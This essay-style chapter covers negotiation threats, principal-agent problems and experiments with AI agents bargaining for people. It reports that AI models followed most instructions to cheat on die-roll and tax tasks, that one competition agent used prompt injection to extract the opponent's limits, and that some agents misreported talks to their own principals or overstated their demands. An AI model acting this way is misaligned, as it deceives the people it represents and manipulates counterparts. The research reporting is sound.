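The money comes from the defendant's wish to avoid legal costs. An even split gives the plaintiff 20 plus half of what the defense would cost, so she makes a profit only if the defense would cost more than 20. She also needs to bargain reasonably well, because a settlement of 25 would be better than going to trial but would still leave her with an overall loss of 5.

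The plaintiff's retainer has to be nonrefundable in practice. If her lawyer would quietly give back 25 when she drops the case, continuing effectively costs her 25. That is more than the 20 she expects to win, so the defendant can ignore her again. He also needs to know about the retainer, because a defendant who thinks she is paying by the hour will expect her to give up.

The retainer gives the plaintiff an incentive to continue but weakens the lawyer's. Once he has the 30, he would rather do no more work, so he may advise her to accept a poor offer or drop the case. To prevent this, the plaintiff must be able to hold him to the agreement, or he must have a reputation he wants to protect.

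The defendant can also pay for his defense in advance. If he has already paid 30, a trial will cost him only another 20 on average. He won't settle for more than that, so a plaintiff who pays a retainer of 30 is bound to lose money. In a single case, this saves the defendant little, because he spends 30 to avoid a settlement of 35. It makes more sense for an insurer or a large company that can use the same legal staff to discourage many claims.

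Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007), in *Advantage Defendant*, also raised a more basic objection to the argument that plaintiffs can make a weak lawsuit credible by spending money on it in stages. They found that the result depends heavily on how the plaintiff and defendant bargain. If the two sides take turns making offers, the plaintiff's option to continue the case doesn't entitle her to an equal share of the savings from avoiding a trial.

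Their reasoning implies that, in the retainer example, the defendant only has to match what the plaintiff would get in court. Similarly, the scrap dealer's standing offer in the earlier example helps the seller only if it beats the deal being negotiated. The plaintiff's alternative is worth 20, so she settles for about 20 and loses 10 after paying the retainer. If she expects this, she won't pay the retainer, even though paying it would make her threat to go to trial credible.

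Even a plaintiff with a strong case may have to do more than hire a lawyer to get a settlement. Hubbard (2018) argues in *Stalling, Conflict, and Settlement* that a defendant may do best to stall until the plaintiff files a lawsuit, even when both sides know all the facts. The two sides then settle after the plaintiff has paid to file.

It is unclear how often plaintiffs use retainers in this way, but they seem to have limited opportunity to do so. Emons and Fluet (2013) report that 92% to 98% of individual plaintiffs in American tort and contract cases pay their lawyers a contingency fee, which is a share of what the plaintiff wins. Most individual defendants pay by the hour.

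A contingency fee moves the cost of a trial from the client to the lawyer. Suppose the lawyer in this example would receive a third of the award and has to cover the 30 in costs. The client would be happy to go to trial because she would expect to gain about 13, but the lawyer would expect to lose about 23. A defendant who looks only at the client's incentives would therefore misjudge the threat, which is credible only if the lawyer can't withdraw or has a strong enough reason to protect a reputation for seeing cases through.

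### Agents who can't give in

The target of a threat can also protect itself by using an agent. A threat is useful only if someone on the other side can give in and would prefer that to suffering the harm, so the target can make sure that the agent who receives the threat can't do what the threatener wants.

In Schelling's examples, a sign on a truck tells robbers that the driver doesn't control the alarm and locks, and a bank vault has a time lock that the staff can't open early. Yale didn't let instructors change a grade once they had recorded it, which protected them from pressure from students. Police officers can write a car's license number on a numbered ticket before speaking to the driver. If they can't erase the number, the driver has less reason to threaten them.

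These measures are particularly useful because agents can be more vulnerable to threats than their principals. A clerk who hands a robber the bank's money loses none of his own, but he might be killed if he refuses. A time lock prevents the clerk from giving in, which removes much of the reason to threaten him.

Negotiators can restrict their authority in the same way. Suppose two countries are discussing tariffs on cheese and cars, and one threatens to raise an unrelated tariff unless it gets a better deal. If the other country's representatives have instructions to discuss only cheese and cars, they have no power to respond to the threat. Schelling notes that this defense depends on keeping the other issue off the agenda.

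A principal can also send someone who doesn't mind the threatened harm. Schelling half-seriously suggests that a driver can win the right of way by being the first with visible insurance against every possible loss. That driver has no reason to avoid an accident, so other drivers have to yield. A negotiator on a fixed wage may be similarly unmoved by a threat to his employer's profits, as long as he keeps his job.

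But making the agent indifferent doesn't protect the principal from the harm. If the seller runs her smear campaign, the buyer still loses 30, even if his agent doesn't care. One proposal for avoiding this is a surrogate goal, which gives the threatener something else to target. The threatener may also turn to someone else. Robbers who learn that the driver has no key may look for the manager who does, and a seller whose threats have no effect on the buyer's agent may call the buyer.

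The target's defense has to be in place, and the threatener has to know about it, before he makes the threat. Schelling points out that being out of town when the messenger arrives is no use if the threatener has already committed himself. A target who can't give in will then suffer the threatened harm.

Limiting an agent's authority also prevents useful concessions. Representatives who can discuss only cheese and cars can't accept a generous offer on wine, and a driver who can't open the truck can't save the cargo from a fire. This defense against threats is most attractive when the principal can rule out the concession a threatener would demand without ruling out many others.

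### Threats through armed proxies

States sometimes threaten their enemies through armed groups that they fund or supply. *Agents of Destruction?* (Byman and Kreps, 2010) analyzes state-sponsored terrorism as a principal-agent relationship. The group may be more willing to fight than its sponsor, which can make the threat of violence easier to believe. However, sponsors often want to be able to deny their involvement and may have little control over the group, and both can make it harder to win concessions.

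Deniability makes retaliation against the sponsor less likely, because the target may not be sure whom to punish, so the sponsor has less reason to hold back. But the target needs to know who is making the demand and what will happen if it complies. A sponsor that denies any link to the group can hardly offer to stop the attacks. It may make the offer privately while denying everything in public, but the target then has to decide whether to trust a sponsor that is openly lying.

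A threat also includes a promise not to do the harm if the target complies, and a sponsor with weak control over the group may be unable to keep that promise. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an attack if the target refuses a demand, and an attack would do 100 units of damage. If the sponsor could prevent any attack after the target complied, complying would reduce the expected damage by 20 units. If the group would still attack 15% of the time, complying would reduce it by only 5 units, so the target would have much less reason to give in, even though an attack after a refusal is just as likely.

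Some loss of control can still help a sponsor that would never order a full attack. Suppose the sponsor would lose 200 in a war and gain 10 from the concession it wants. It wouldn't choose to start the war, but it might accept a 2% risk of one, which is an average loss of 4. It can create such a risk by arming a group that might start a war on its own. This is a form of brinkmanship, in which one side deliberately raises the chance of a disaster that neither side wants. The sponsor must still be able to lower the risk when the target complies.

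A sponsor could show that it has this control by announcing a pause in the attacks and making sure the group keeps to it. That would make its promise to stop more believable but its involvement much harder to deny.

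## Do people act more harshly when someone else negotiates for them?

States that arm militant groups may hope the target won't know whom to punish. People in ordinary negotiations can also use an agent to avoid blame, and perhaps guilt. Suppose the seller could get 80 instead of 50 by threatening to spread a damaging story about the buyer, but she would be ashamed to do it. She can tell her agent to get the best price he can, without asking how he'll do it. If he makes the threat and the buyer pays, she gains 30 without making or requesting the threat herself.

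People turn down some profitable lies because they don't want to see themselves, or be seen by others, as dishonest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, call this a moral cost. Delegation can reduce it for the principal, but a human agent faces it too and may refuse to lie.

### Hiring someone to be selfish

In a dictator game, one person divides some money and the recipient has no say, so the dictator doesn't need a skilled or tough negotiator. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, had principals repeatedly either divide the money themselves or hire agents to do it. Recipients got significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing.

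The principals could have kept all the money without an agent. Hamman and colleagues suggest that people delegate partly to avoid direct responsibility for selfish behavior. The agent may not feel responsible either, because he can tell himself he is only carrying out orders.

This suggests that an agent may make threats without the principal having to give a shameful instruction. For example, a seller who keeps rehiring whichever agent brings back the most money may end up with one who threatens buyers, even if she never mentions threats.

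### Who gets the blame?

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured how much blame a principal can avoid by delegating. Each group had a principal, an agent and two recipients. The principal could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to the principal and agent and 1 to each recipient. The principal could also make the agent choose between these two options. Afterwards, one recipient could spend 1 point to take up to 7 points from the others.

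The table shows the average number of points that recipients took away in each case.

| Who chose, and what | Taken from the principal | Taken from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Principal chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Agent chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Agent chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Principal chose the fair split | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Principals who delegated earned 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for those who chose the fair split themselves and 4.73 for those who chose the unfair one. Many seem to have anticipated this, since 56% delegated when recipients could punish, compared with 17% when recipients couldn't punish anyone. In a version with ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and recipients didn't get better at blaming the principal.

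However, delegation didn't make the outcomes harsher here. When recipients could punish, 39% of groups ended up with the unfair split if delegation was possible and 38% if it wasn't. The researchers assigned the agents at random, and 60% of the agents who got to choose picked the fair split. A principal who can pick a ruthless agent is more likely to get a harsh outcome.

Agents who chose the unfair split kept about 5.04 points after punishment, only slightly more than the 4.80 kept by those who chose the fair one. An agent may therefore want extra pay for making a threat if he expects the opponent to retaliate against him.

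Some principals could delegate the choice to a die roll instead of a person. The roll had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split, and when it did, recipients took 2.98 points from the principal, compared with 4.64 when the principal chose that split directly. The 2.98 points were still more than twice what principals lost when a human agent chose the unfair split. People can apparently shift some blame onto chance, but less than they can shift onto a person who could have chosen differently.

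Bartling and Fischbacher propose dividing responsibility according to how much each person's action raised the probability of the unfair outcome. Suppose observers think there is a 39% chance of an unfair split before anyone acts, and a 40% chance once the principal has delegated. If the agent then chooses the unfair split, the principal has added 1 percentage point and the agent 60, so the agent bears nearly all the responsibility. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on how unequal the outcome was or how unkind each person's intentions were.

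By this measure, a principal has the weakest excuse when her threat is easiest to believe, which is when the agent is almost certain to carry it out. If she picks an agent who everyone thinks is 95% likely to be unfair, her choice adds 56 points to the chance of an unfair outcome and the agent's adds only 5, so most of the responsibility is hers.

### Agents who have no choice

Principals may still escape some blame when the agent has no choice. In the main experiment in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011), one player had $10 to split with a recipient but could first sell the right to split it to an intermediary. The intermediary couldn't refuse to buy and had to keep at least the price it paid, so a price of $10 left nothing for the recipient. A fourth player could then reduce the first player's earnings.

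Players who kept all $10 lost an average of $5.22 to punishment. Those who sold the right to an intermediary for $10 lost $4.30, about 18% less, although the recipient got nothing in either case and the intermediary couldn't have changed that. The difference was smaller for less greedy choices, and it almost disappeared for players who ended up with $7.

The discount also depended on the situation. In a version about taking money from someone rather than keeping it, the average punishment for ending up with $10 was $4.08 without an intermediary and $3.67 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another version, with 24 participants, the first player could force an intermediary to take the recipient's money and hand it over. Doing so reduced the punishment for ending up with $10 from $7.67 to $6.38, but made no difference at $8 or less.

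Carrying out a threat usually means doing harm, which is more like taking than keeping. A seller who sends an agent to threaten a buyer may get some protection from the anger of onlookers, such as other customers, but Coffman's results suggest that this protection is unreliable.

### Asking a machine to cheat

Köbis and colleagues tested whether people ask for more dishonesty when they can be vague about it. Participants privately saw ten die rolls and earned 1 cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and the maximum, for reporting ten sixes, was 60.

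In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Those who used the machine instructed it in one of three ways. The table shows approximately how many people were honest.

| Method | What the participant decided | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Each report | 95% |
| Rules | Which number the machine should report for each possible roll | 75% |
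| Examples | Which of three sets of example reports to train the machine on | 50% |
| Goal | Where to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

Someone who turns a dial towards profit may get the same result as someone who writes a rule to report a 6 after rolling a 2, but without spelling out the lie.

A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half delegated regardless of which method was available, although the researchers had expected the vaguer methods to attract more people. Among those who delegated, the rates of honesty were nearly the same as in the first study, so the option to be vague still changed what people asked the machine to do.

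People usually instruct an AI agent in ordinary language, so the researchers also had 390 participants write instructions for both a human and a machine. By the participants' own descriptions, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between instructions for humans and for machines. In a similar experiment on tax evasion, participants wanted machine agents to declare slightly less of their income on average (82.9%) than human agents (85.0%).

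The human and AI agents differed much more. Human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they earned more by complying. The AI models followed about 95% of these instructions in the die task and 60% in the tax task. The four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may differ for current models.

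Warnings reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the participant's instructions, was more effective than a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair. But the company that builds or runs the agent would find it hard to write such a ban for every kind of misconduct.

A human lawyer who refuses to make a cruel threat protects the opponent, and perhaps the client too. If AI agents refuse less often, opponents could face more cruel threats even if principals are no more willing to ask for them. Principals may also prefer agents that are less likely to refuse. In an additional study by Köbis and colleagues, people who chose agents based on how they had previously reported die rolls preferred dishonest ones, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine.

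### People who programmed fairer agents

Other experiments found that people became fairer when they acted through a machine. In *Social decisions and fairness change when people’s interests are represented by autonomous agents* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018), 197 people divided 20 lottery tickets with someone else. Those who programmed an agent to make the offer gave away 7.22 tickets on average, compared with 6.39 for those who made it themselves. The agents had almost no autonomy and made whatever offer the participant had chosen.

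The same people gave 6.34 tickets when the other side used an agent and 7.27 when a human played in person. A principal who sends a machine may therefore receive a worse offer. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) reports that agents built on language models can avoid such a disadvantage if they act fairly, but not if they are selfish or altruistic.

Fairness in these experiments also included refusing unfair offers. In the second experiment, participants received an offer of 2 or 3 of the 20 tickets. Of those who responded in person, 62% accepted, compared with 39% of those who had programmed an agent. These figures combine results from an ultimatum game and a version in which only the person who refuses loses their tickets.

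A third experiment tested whether people who program an agent accept fewer unfair offers because they have to decide in advance. Participants who programmed an agent accepted unfair offers at a rate of 45%, compared with 46% for those who had no agent but said beforehand how they would respond to every possible offer, and 60% for those who waited to see the offer. The software itself therefore doesn't seem to have mattered much. The researchers suggest that people rely more on general principles when they have to consider every case at once.

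The final experiment was a negotiation over the price, warranty and financing of mobile phones. The other side was a script that made stingy offers and conceded very little. People who negotiated for themselves reached a deal 44% of the time, compared with 23% for those who had trained an agent. The trained agents also demanded more at the end, 484 of a possible 760 points, compared with 307 for people who negotiated for themselves.

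People who would offer more through an agent might also be more willing to lose a deal because the other side was unfair. Planning ahead may discourage a principal who wants to make a threat from demanding too much, but it may also make her readier to program a punishment that hurts both sides.

The effect also appears outside bargaining. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), de Melo, Marsella and Gratch found that people program self-driving cars to be more cooperative than they would be as drivers. They attribute this to people focusing less on selfish short-term rewards when they program the car.

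Other results are mixed. De Melo and colleagues (2018) cite one study in which people made tougher demands through a programmed agent than in person, and others that found no difference. People's views about what an agent may do also seem easy to change. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that dealing with an artificial agent could greatly change which negotiating tactics people endorsed for their own representatives.

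### Rules and goals

The experiments by Köbis and colleagues and those by de Melo and colleagues asked principals to do different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A participant who programs an agent to reject an offer of 3 tickets has to decide how it should respond to that offer, while one who sets a dial to "maximize profit" can leave the details to the machine. Having to specify each action may force people to confront what they are choosing, which they may find easier to avoid when they only state a goal.

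This is an interpretation, because neither team varied the type of instruction in a bargaining game. Köbis and colleagues found that people were more honest when they delegated with rules than with goals, which supports part of it. But even with rules, people were less honest than when they reported the rolls themselves, so being explicit doesn't always make people who delegate behave better. The type of task may also matter, because cheating on a die roll takes money from the researchers, while a low offer leaves another participant with less.

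The use of examples doesn't settle the matter either, because a principal can train an agent with examples without deciding what it should do in each case. In the phone negotiation, participants made those decisions themselves by responding to 21 sample offers, three for each round. In the die task, they only chose one of three ready-made sets of examples.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest.

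Most of these tasks involved sharing money or reporting a number, and none had a principal threaten anyone. If the interpretation is right, a seller writing instructions in ordinary language would be less likely to write "if he refuses to pay 80, send the story to his employer" than "get at least 80, whatever it takes". But in the die task, people who wrote their own instructions asked for cheating about as often as those who had to set exact rules, so people may not always be vague when they can.

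## How well do AI agents bargain for the people they represent?

Companies and individuals already use AI agents to negotiate. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), Walmart uses Pactum's AI agents to handle small contracts with thousands of suppliers. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) mentions Pine AI, whose agents negotiate bills and cancel subscriptions by phone. Li and Shi also point out that developers have mostly built and tested AI agents to help whoever they are talking to, but in a negotiation that person is the opponent.

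*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which people exploited AI negotiators by being persistent or giving them manipulative prompts, and in which the AI conceded where a person would have held out.

An agent can help its principal by finding a deal that is worth more to both sides, or by winning the principal a larger share of the value. It can also lose a deal both sides would have wanted, or accept a bad one. Most experiments so far used models from 2024 and 2025, which newer models have since replaced.

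### A market run by AI agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings in December 2025. Each had a budget of $100 and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude, Anthropic's AI model, what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. The researchers used the answers to write instructions for each person's agent. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging platform without consulting anyone.

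The researchers ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most capable models at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Participants found out which market was real only after completing a survey. The real market was one of the all-Opus ones. Its agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods.

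Agents running the better model, Opus, got better prices than agents running Haiku. The same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent. Among items that sold in at least two of the markets, Opus agents earned $2.68 more per item as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, which are large differences given the median price of $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Some of the price gap may come from Opus agents finding better trading partners, because the researchers could randomly assign models but not who traded with whom.

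Participants didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest preference for Opus. But participants saw their results from all four markets before answering. An ordinary principal sees only one result, so she would find it even harder to tell that she needs a better agent.

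Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to its chance of a sale or the prices it got. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining sold their items for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After the researchers accounted for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. An asking price is also an instruction to the agent, so this result is mainly about bargaining style. The higher asking prices may have raised the sale prices, or those sellers may have had more valuable things to sell.

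In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, employees in six offices traded books through Claude agents. The researchers then reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions.

The agents traded well but didn't know enough about their principals. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A similar problem arose in *Project Deal*, where one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

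All of these participants were Anthropic employees trading with colleagues, and some had asked their agents to be nice. An agent that does well among friendly colleagues might do worse against a company trying to exploit it.

### When people write the instructions themselves

Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, found that the instructions participants wrote for their agents mattered a great deal. The agents negotiated over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide.

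Each participant wrote instructions for both a buyer and a seller, and could test them in simulations as often as they liked. Their bonus depended on how much of the $4,000 their agents won, so they all had the same goal. For comparison, pairs of people negotiated over the same car in real time.

*Agentic Interactions* reports that results varied at least as much when AI agents negotiated for people as when people negotiated for themselves. The agents would have reached similar prices if they had all bargained in much the same way. According to Bronevetsky (2026), in notes on a talk called *Agentic Interactions*, the most common result between people was an even split. The agents' results were widely spread, with peaks at an even split and at zero.

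Much of this variation, 73% according to Bronevetsky's notes, depended on who had written the instructions. Differences in the instructions themselves could explain 63%, and the writers' measured characteristics, such as demographics and negotiating experience, about 17%. These shares overlap because people's characteristics affect what they write. The agents had no information about the writers, but a writer's gender still helped to predict the result, and the gender gap was the reverse of the one between human negotiators.

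Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an AI agent to pursue one's own goals. This may be a different skill from negotiating. If so, people who have always done well in negotiations could lose that advantage when they use agents, while others gain one.

They also describe a problem they call specification hazard. They treat the agent's instructions as a contract, and no contract can cover every situation. A seller who writes "try to get $20,000" hasn't said whether the agent should accept $19,900 or hold out for $21,000 if the buyer seems keen. The agent will decide as its training has led it to, and she can't inspect that directly.

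A principal could offer a human agent a commission, which would give the agent a reason to serve her interests in some situations her instructions don't cover. An AI agent doesn't work for money, so the result depends more on how well its training matches what she wants. Any loss from a mismatch is a form of residual loss, as it would be with a human agent. She can reduce it by testing her instructions beforehand, as these participants did, but only for situations she thinks to test.

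### Why the two experiments disagree about instructions

Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is in some tension with that of Imas and colleagues. One likely reason is that the participants in *Project Deal* didn't write their agents' instructions. Claude interviewed them, and the researchers turned their answers into instructions. This probably removed much of the advantage of people who are good at instructing an AI model.

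The experiments also measured different things. Anthropic compared people who had asked for aggressive bargaining with people who hadn't, while Imas and colleagues looked at everything in the instructions. Two agents told to be aggressive may still open at different prices, concede at different speeds and have different limits. The car experiment by Imas and colleagues would capture those differences, but Anthropic's comparison would not.

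An effect was also easier to detect in the car experiment. Everyone negotiated over the same car with the same $4,000 at stake, whereas the participants in *Project Deal* listed more than 500 different items. With only 69 people, the effect of an aggressive style would have had to be fairly large to stand out. *Project Swap* suggests this isn't the whole explanation, because the researchers ran its markets many times. But they chose the alternative instructions themselves, so the experiment didn't test how much ordinary people's instructions differ.

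Findings also differ on how much the model matters. Imas and colleagues found that using better models made little difference. A negotiation over one car, with both sides' alternatives already known, may give a stronger model less room to show its advantage than a market where agents have to find trading partners. Whether the model or the instructions matter more also depends on how much each varies. If a study compares two very different models but two similar sets of instructions, the model will appear to matter more.

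### Friendly agents and forceful ones

If every agent runs on the same model, differences between them must come mainly from their instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition organised at MIT in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Every agent negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and a job offer, for a total of well over 120,000 negotiations.

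The researchers used another AI model to score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. Warm agents reached deals more often, so they earned more in the tenancy and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions on several issues. But when there was a deal, warm agents got a smaller share and dominant agents got a larger one.

An agent can get less from each deal but more overall. Suppose a warm agent makes a deal 90% of the time and gets 45 out of 100 points in each, while a colder agent makes a deal 75% of the time and gets 50. If a failed negotiation earns nothing, the warm agent averages 40.5 points and the colder one 37.5. A principal who can easily find another buyer might still prefer the colder agent, because she loses little when a negotiation fails.

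The winning style may depend on the model, since GPT-4o-mini may respond to friendliness more than newer models do. All the negotiations were also one-off. People chose their own instructions, so those who asked for warmth may have done other things differently too.

One of the best agents at winning a large share used prompt injection, which wouldn't work on a person. It inserted text that the opposing model treated as an instruction, and this got the opponent to reveal what it was prepared to offer. If the opponent then proposed something worse, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept that.

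This agent ranked in the bottom 12% for how satisfied its opponents were with the negotiation. That hurt its overall score, because the competition counted satisfaction as well as money. A principal making a single deal with a stranger might not care how satisfied the other side was.

The agent that earned the most in the tenancy and job negotiations had instructions to prepare step by step before making an offer. It had to work out its goals, the value of each term, its limits and the opponent's likely priorities, and keep this reasoning hidden from the opponent. It was also among the best at finding deals that were good for both sides, and its opponents gave it the second-highest satisfaction rating. Many newer models reason before answering by default, so the same instructions might help them less.

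### How close do agents come to the theoretical best?

A competition can show that one agent is better than another, but both may be far from the best possible result. Liang and Xu compared nine models with the equilibrium of a bargaining model in which one side has private information. A buyer who will resell a product for 60 per unit negotiates with a seller who can make it for 30. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, but the seller thinks each is equally likely. Their profits are

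buyer's profit = 60 × expected sales − payment

seller's profit = payment − 30 × quantity

An unsold unit and a missed sale each lose 30, so the best order equals average demand. If demand follows a bell curve with the spread Liang and Xu used, the two sides can make about 2,160 together when demand is high and 960 when it is low. Ordering 60 units, halfway between the best orders for high and low demand, would reduce their joint profit by about 366 in either case. The payment affects only how they divide the profit.

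Liang and Xu's benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side follows the best plan given its beliefs and updates those beliefs sensibly after seeing the other's offers. In this equilibrium, the sides always agree within two rounds.

The table shows the results when each model negotiated with a copy of itself.

| Models | Share of possible joint profit | Average rounds | Deals that lost one side money |
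|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | None |

The agents created nearly all the value they could have. They reached a deal 98.9% of the time, and most of the lost profit came from poorly chosen terms rather than failed talks. When the seller's agent made the first offer, it proposed about 60 units on average, a compromise that suits neither high nor low demand. The stronger models usually corrected this over the next few rounds.

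Those extra rounds can reduce profit if deals lose value with delay. If each round cut a deal's value by 10%, so that a third-round deal was worth 81% of the same deal in the first round, the agents would have lost about 25% of the possible profit, compared with 2.5% in equilibrium. Liang and Xu treat this calculation as a stress test because programs can exchange offers in seconds. Delay would matter more if a manager had to approve every offer.

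A deal that loses money for one side often transfers value to the other without destroying much. If a buyer's agent pays 4,700 for 80 units when demand is high, the buyer loses about 139 and the seller gains 2,300. GPT-4o-mini made loss-making deals in 36% of its negotiations, nearly always at the buyer's expense, despite instructions to refuse them. A simple calculation before signing would catch these mistakes.

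The division of the profit depended partly on which company made the models. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer got an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. When the best models from different companies met, Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller, although it was one of the most capable models in the study.

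When both models came from the same provider, the stronger one got more of the profit. GPT-5.2 got about 65% when selling to GPT-5-mini and 52% when buying from it. The results of *Project Deal*, which used two Anthropic models, fit this pattern. A principal choosing between providers can't assume that the more capable model will win her a larger share, so she would do better to test the models in the role she needs, whether buying or selling.

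Liang and Xu also told the agents how patient each side was. When the buyer was patient and the seller was in a hurry, the buyer got 71% of the profit. When the positions were reversed, the buyer got 40%. The buyer's equilibrium shares are 91% and 13%, so the agents responded to patience but stayed closer to an even split. Patience explained more of the variation in the split than the level of demand, who made the first offer or how capable the model was, but all four factors together explained only about 15% of it.

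As a cheap alternative to hiring a bolder negotiator, a principal can tell her agent to act as if she can wait forever, even if she can't. But in the experiment, each agent knew how patient the other was supposed to be, so the instruction worked like a contract that the opponent could see. An opponent who had to rely on the agent's own claim of patience might not concede. The agents also knew every cost and profit formula, which real negotiators rarely do.

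### Advisers, coaches and delegates

People may also get less from a good agent because they don't let it negotiate. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each player had chips of different colors, whose value to them the others didn't know, and proposed trades such as 7 red chips for 3 green ones. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025:

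- An adviser suggested a move, which the player could change.
- A coach commented on a move the player had already planned.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

Players could use the help or ignore it on each turn. Afterwards, 44% said they would choose the adviser if they played again, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% none of them. Many who liked the adviser said it left them in control.

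Groups did best with the delegate. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI had achieved about 54% of the possible gains from trade. Access to the delegate raised this by 8 percentage points, the coach by 3, and the adviser by less than 1. The delegate's effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, so it is only suggestive.

The delegate seems to have helped by proposing larger, less even trades that benefited both sides. People tend to prefer cautious trades, such as one chip for one chip. Players with an adviser changed or replaced about 30% of its offers, and players with a coach usually kept their original offer regardless of its advice. As a result, some of the AI's better ideas never reached the other players. It was reasonable for players to be wary of the AI's suggestions, because the researchers had deliberately not told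 them how good it was.

Players who didn't use the delegate for their own offers may have gained even more than those who did. On average, they earned 21.8% of the group's possible gains, compared with 20.1% for users and 17.9% for players in the earlier experiment without AI. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the offers those players received, since the delegate gave up a little of its principal's gain to make a trade more attractive to others.

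The non-users' gain wasn't significant after correction. People also chose whether to use the delegate, so the non-users may simply have been better players. But if the effect is real, a principal may pay for an agent whose benefits go largely to the people she trades with. In a game about dividing a fixed sum, the same generosity would lose her money.

### Staying involved in the talks

Newer models sometimes do better when the principal stays involved. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, in 11,200 runs of seven negotiation games. In half the runs, both agents had only their principals' written preferences. In the other half, one agent could privately consult its principal, played by another AI model, and needed the principal's consent to close a deal.

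Agents with a principal to consult earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one. A conversation before the talks was enough to produce about half of that gain. The gain depended on what the principal said, because it disappeared when she answered every question with a message like "I'll leave it to you". Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception, with an average gain of only 1.7%, which could be due to chance.

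This seems to conflict with the trading experiment, where people got the best results by leaving decisions to the AI. The kind of game may explain the difference. Consulting the principal helped most when the sides bargained over a single price or divided $100. It made no significant difference in the two games where they divided several kinds of goods and, as in the chip game, could both gain by finding the right exchange. A demanding principal can make an agent hold out longer, but that doesn't help it find a better trade. When the sides negotiate only over price, the principal's gain is also usually the opponent's loss.

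Agents with a principal were also more likely to exaggerate her demands. They presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17% of runs, compared with 3% for agents with no principal to consult. In one case, the principal described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the opponent it was non-negotiable. These exaggerations had almost no relationship with how much the agent earned, although Schelling thought such claims could win concessions if the opponent believed them.

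Some agents also misled their own principals. In 14% of the runs with a principal, the agent misreported the talks, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or invented a reason to hurry. The rate ranged from 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest model in the group, to under 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. In one run, an agent urged its principal to accept a price, saying the seller wouldn't go lower, although the seller had never said so.

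This behavior didn't earn the agents more, so it looks more like error than strategy. It could still lead a principal to approve a bad deal, because the principals in these experiments couldn't read the messages between the two agents and had to rely on their own agent's account.

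## How do agency costs change when the negotiator is a program?

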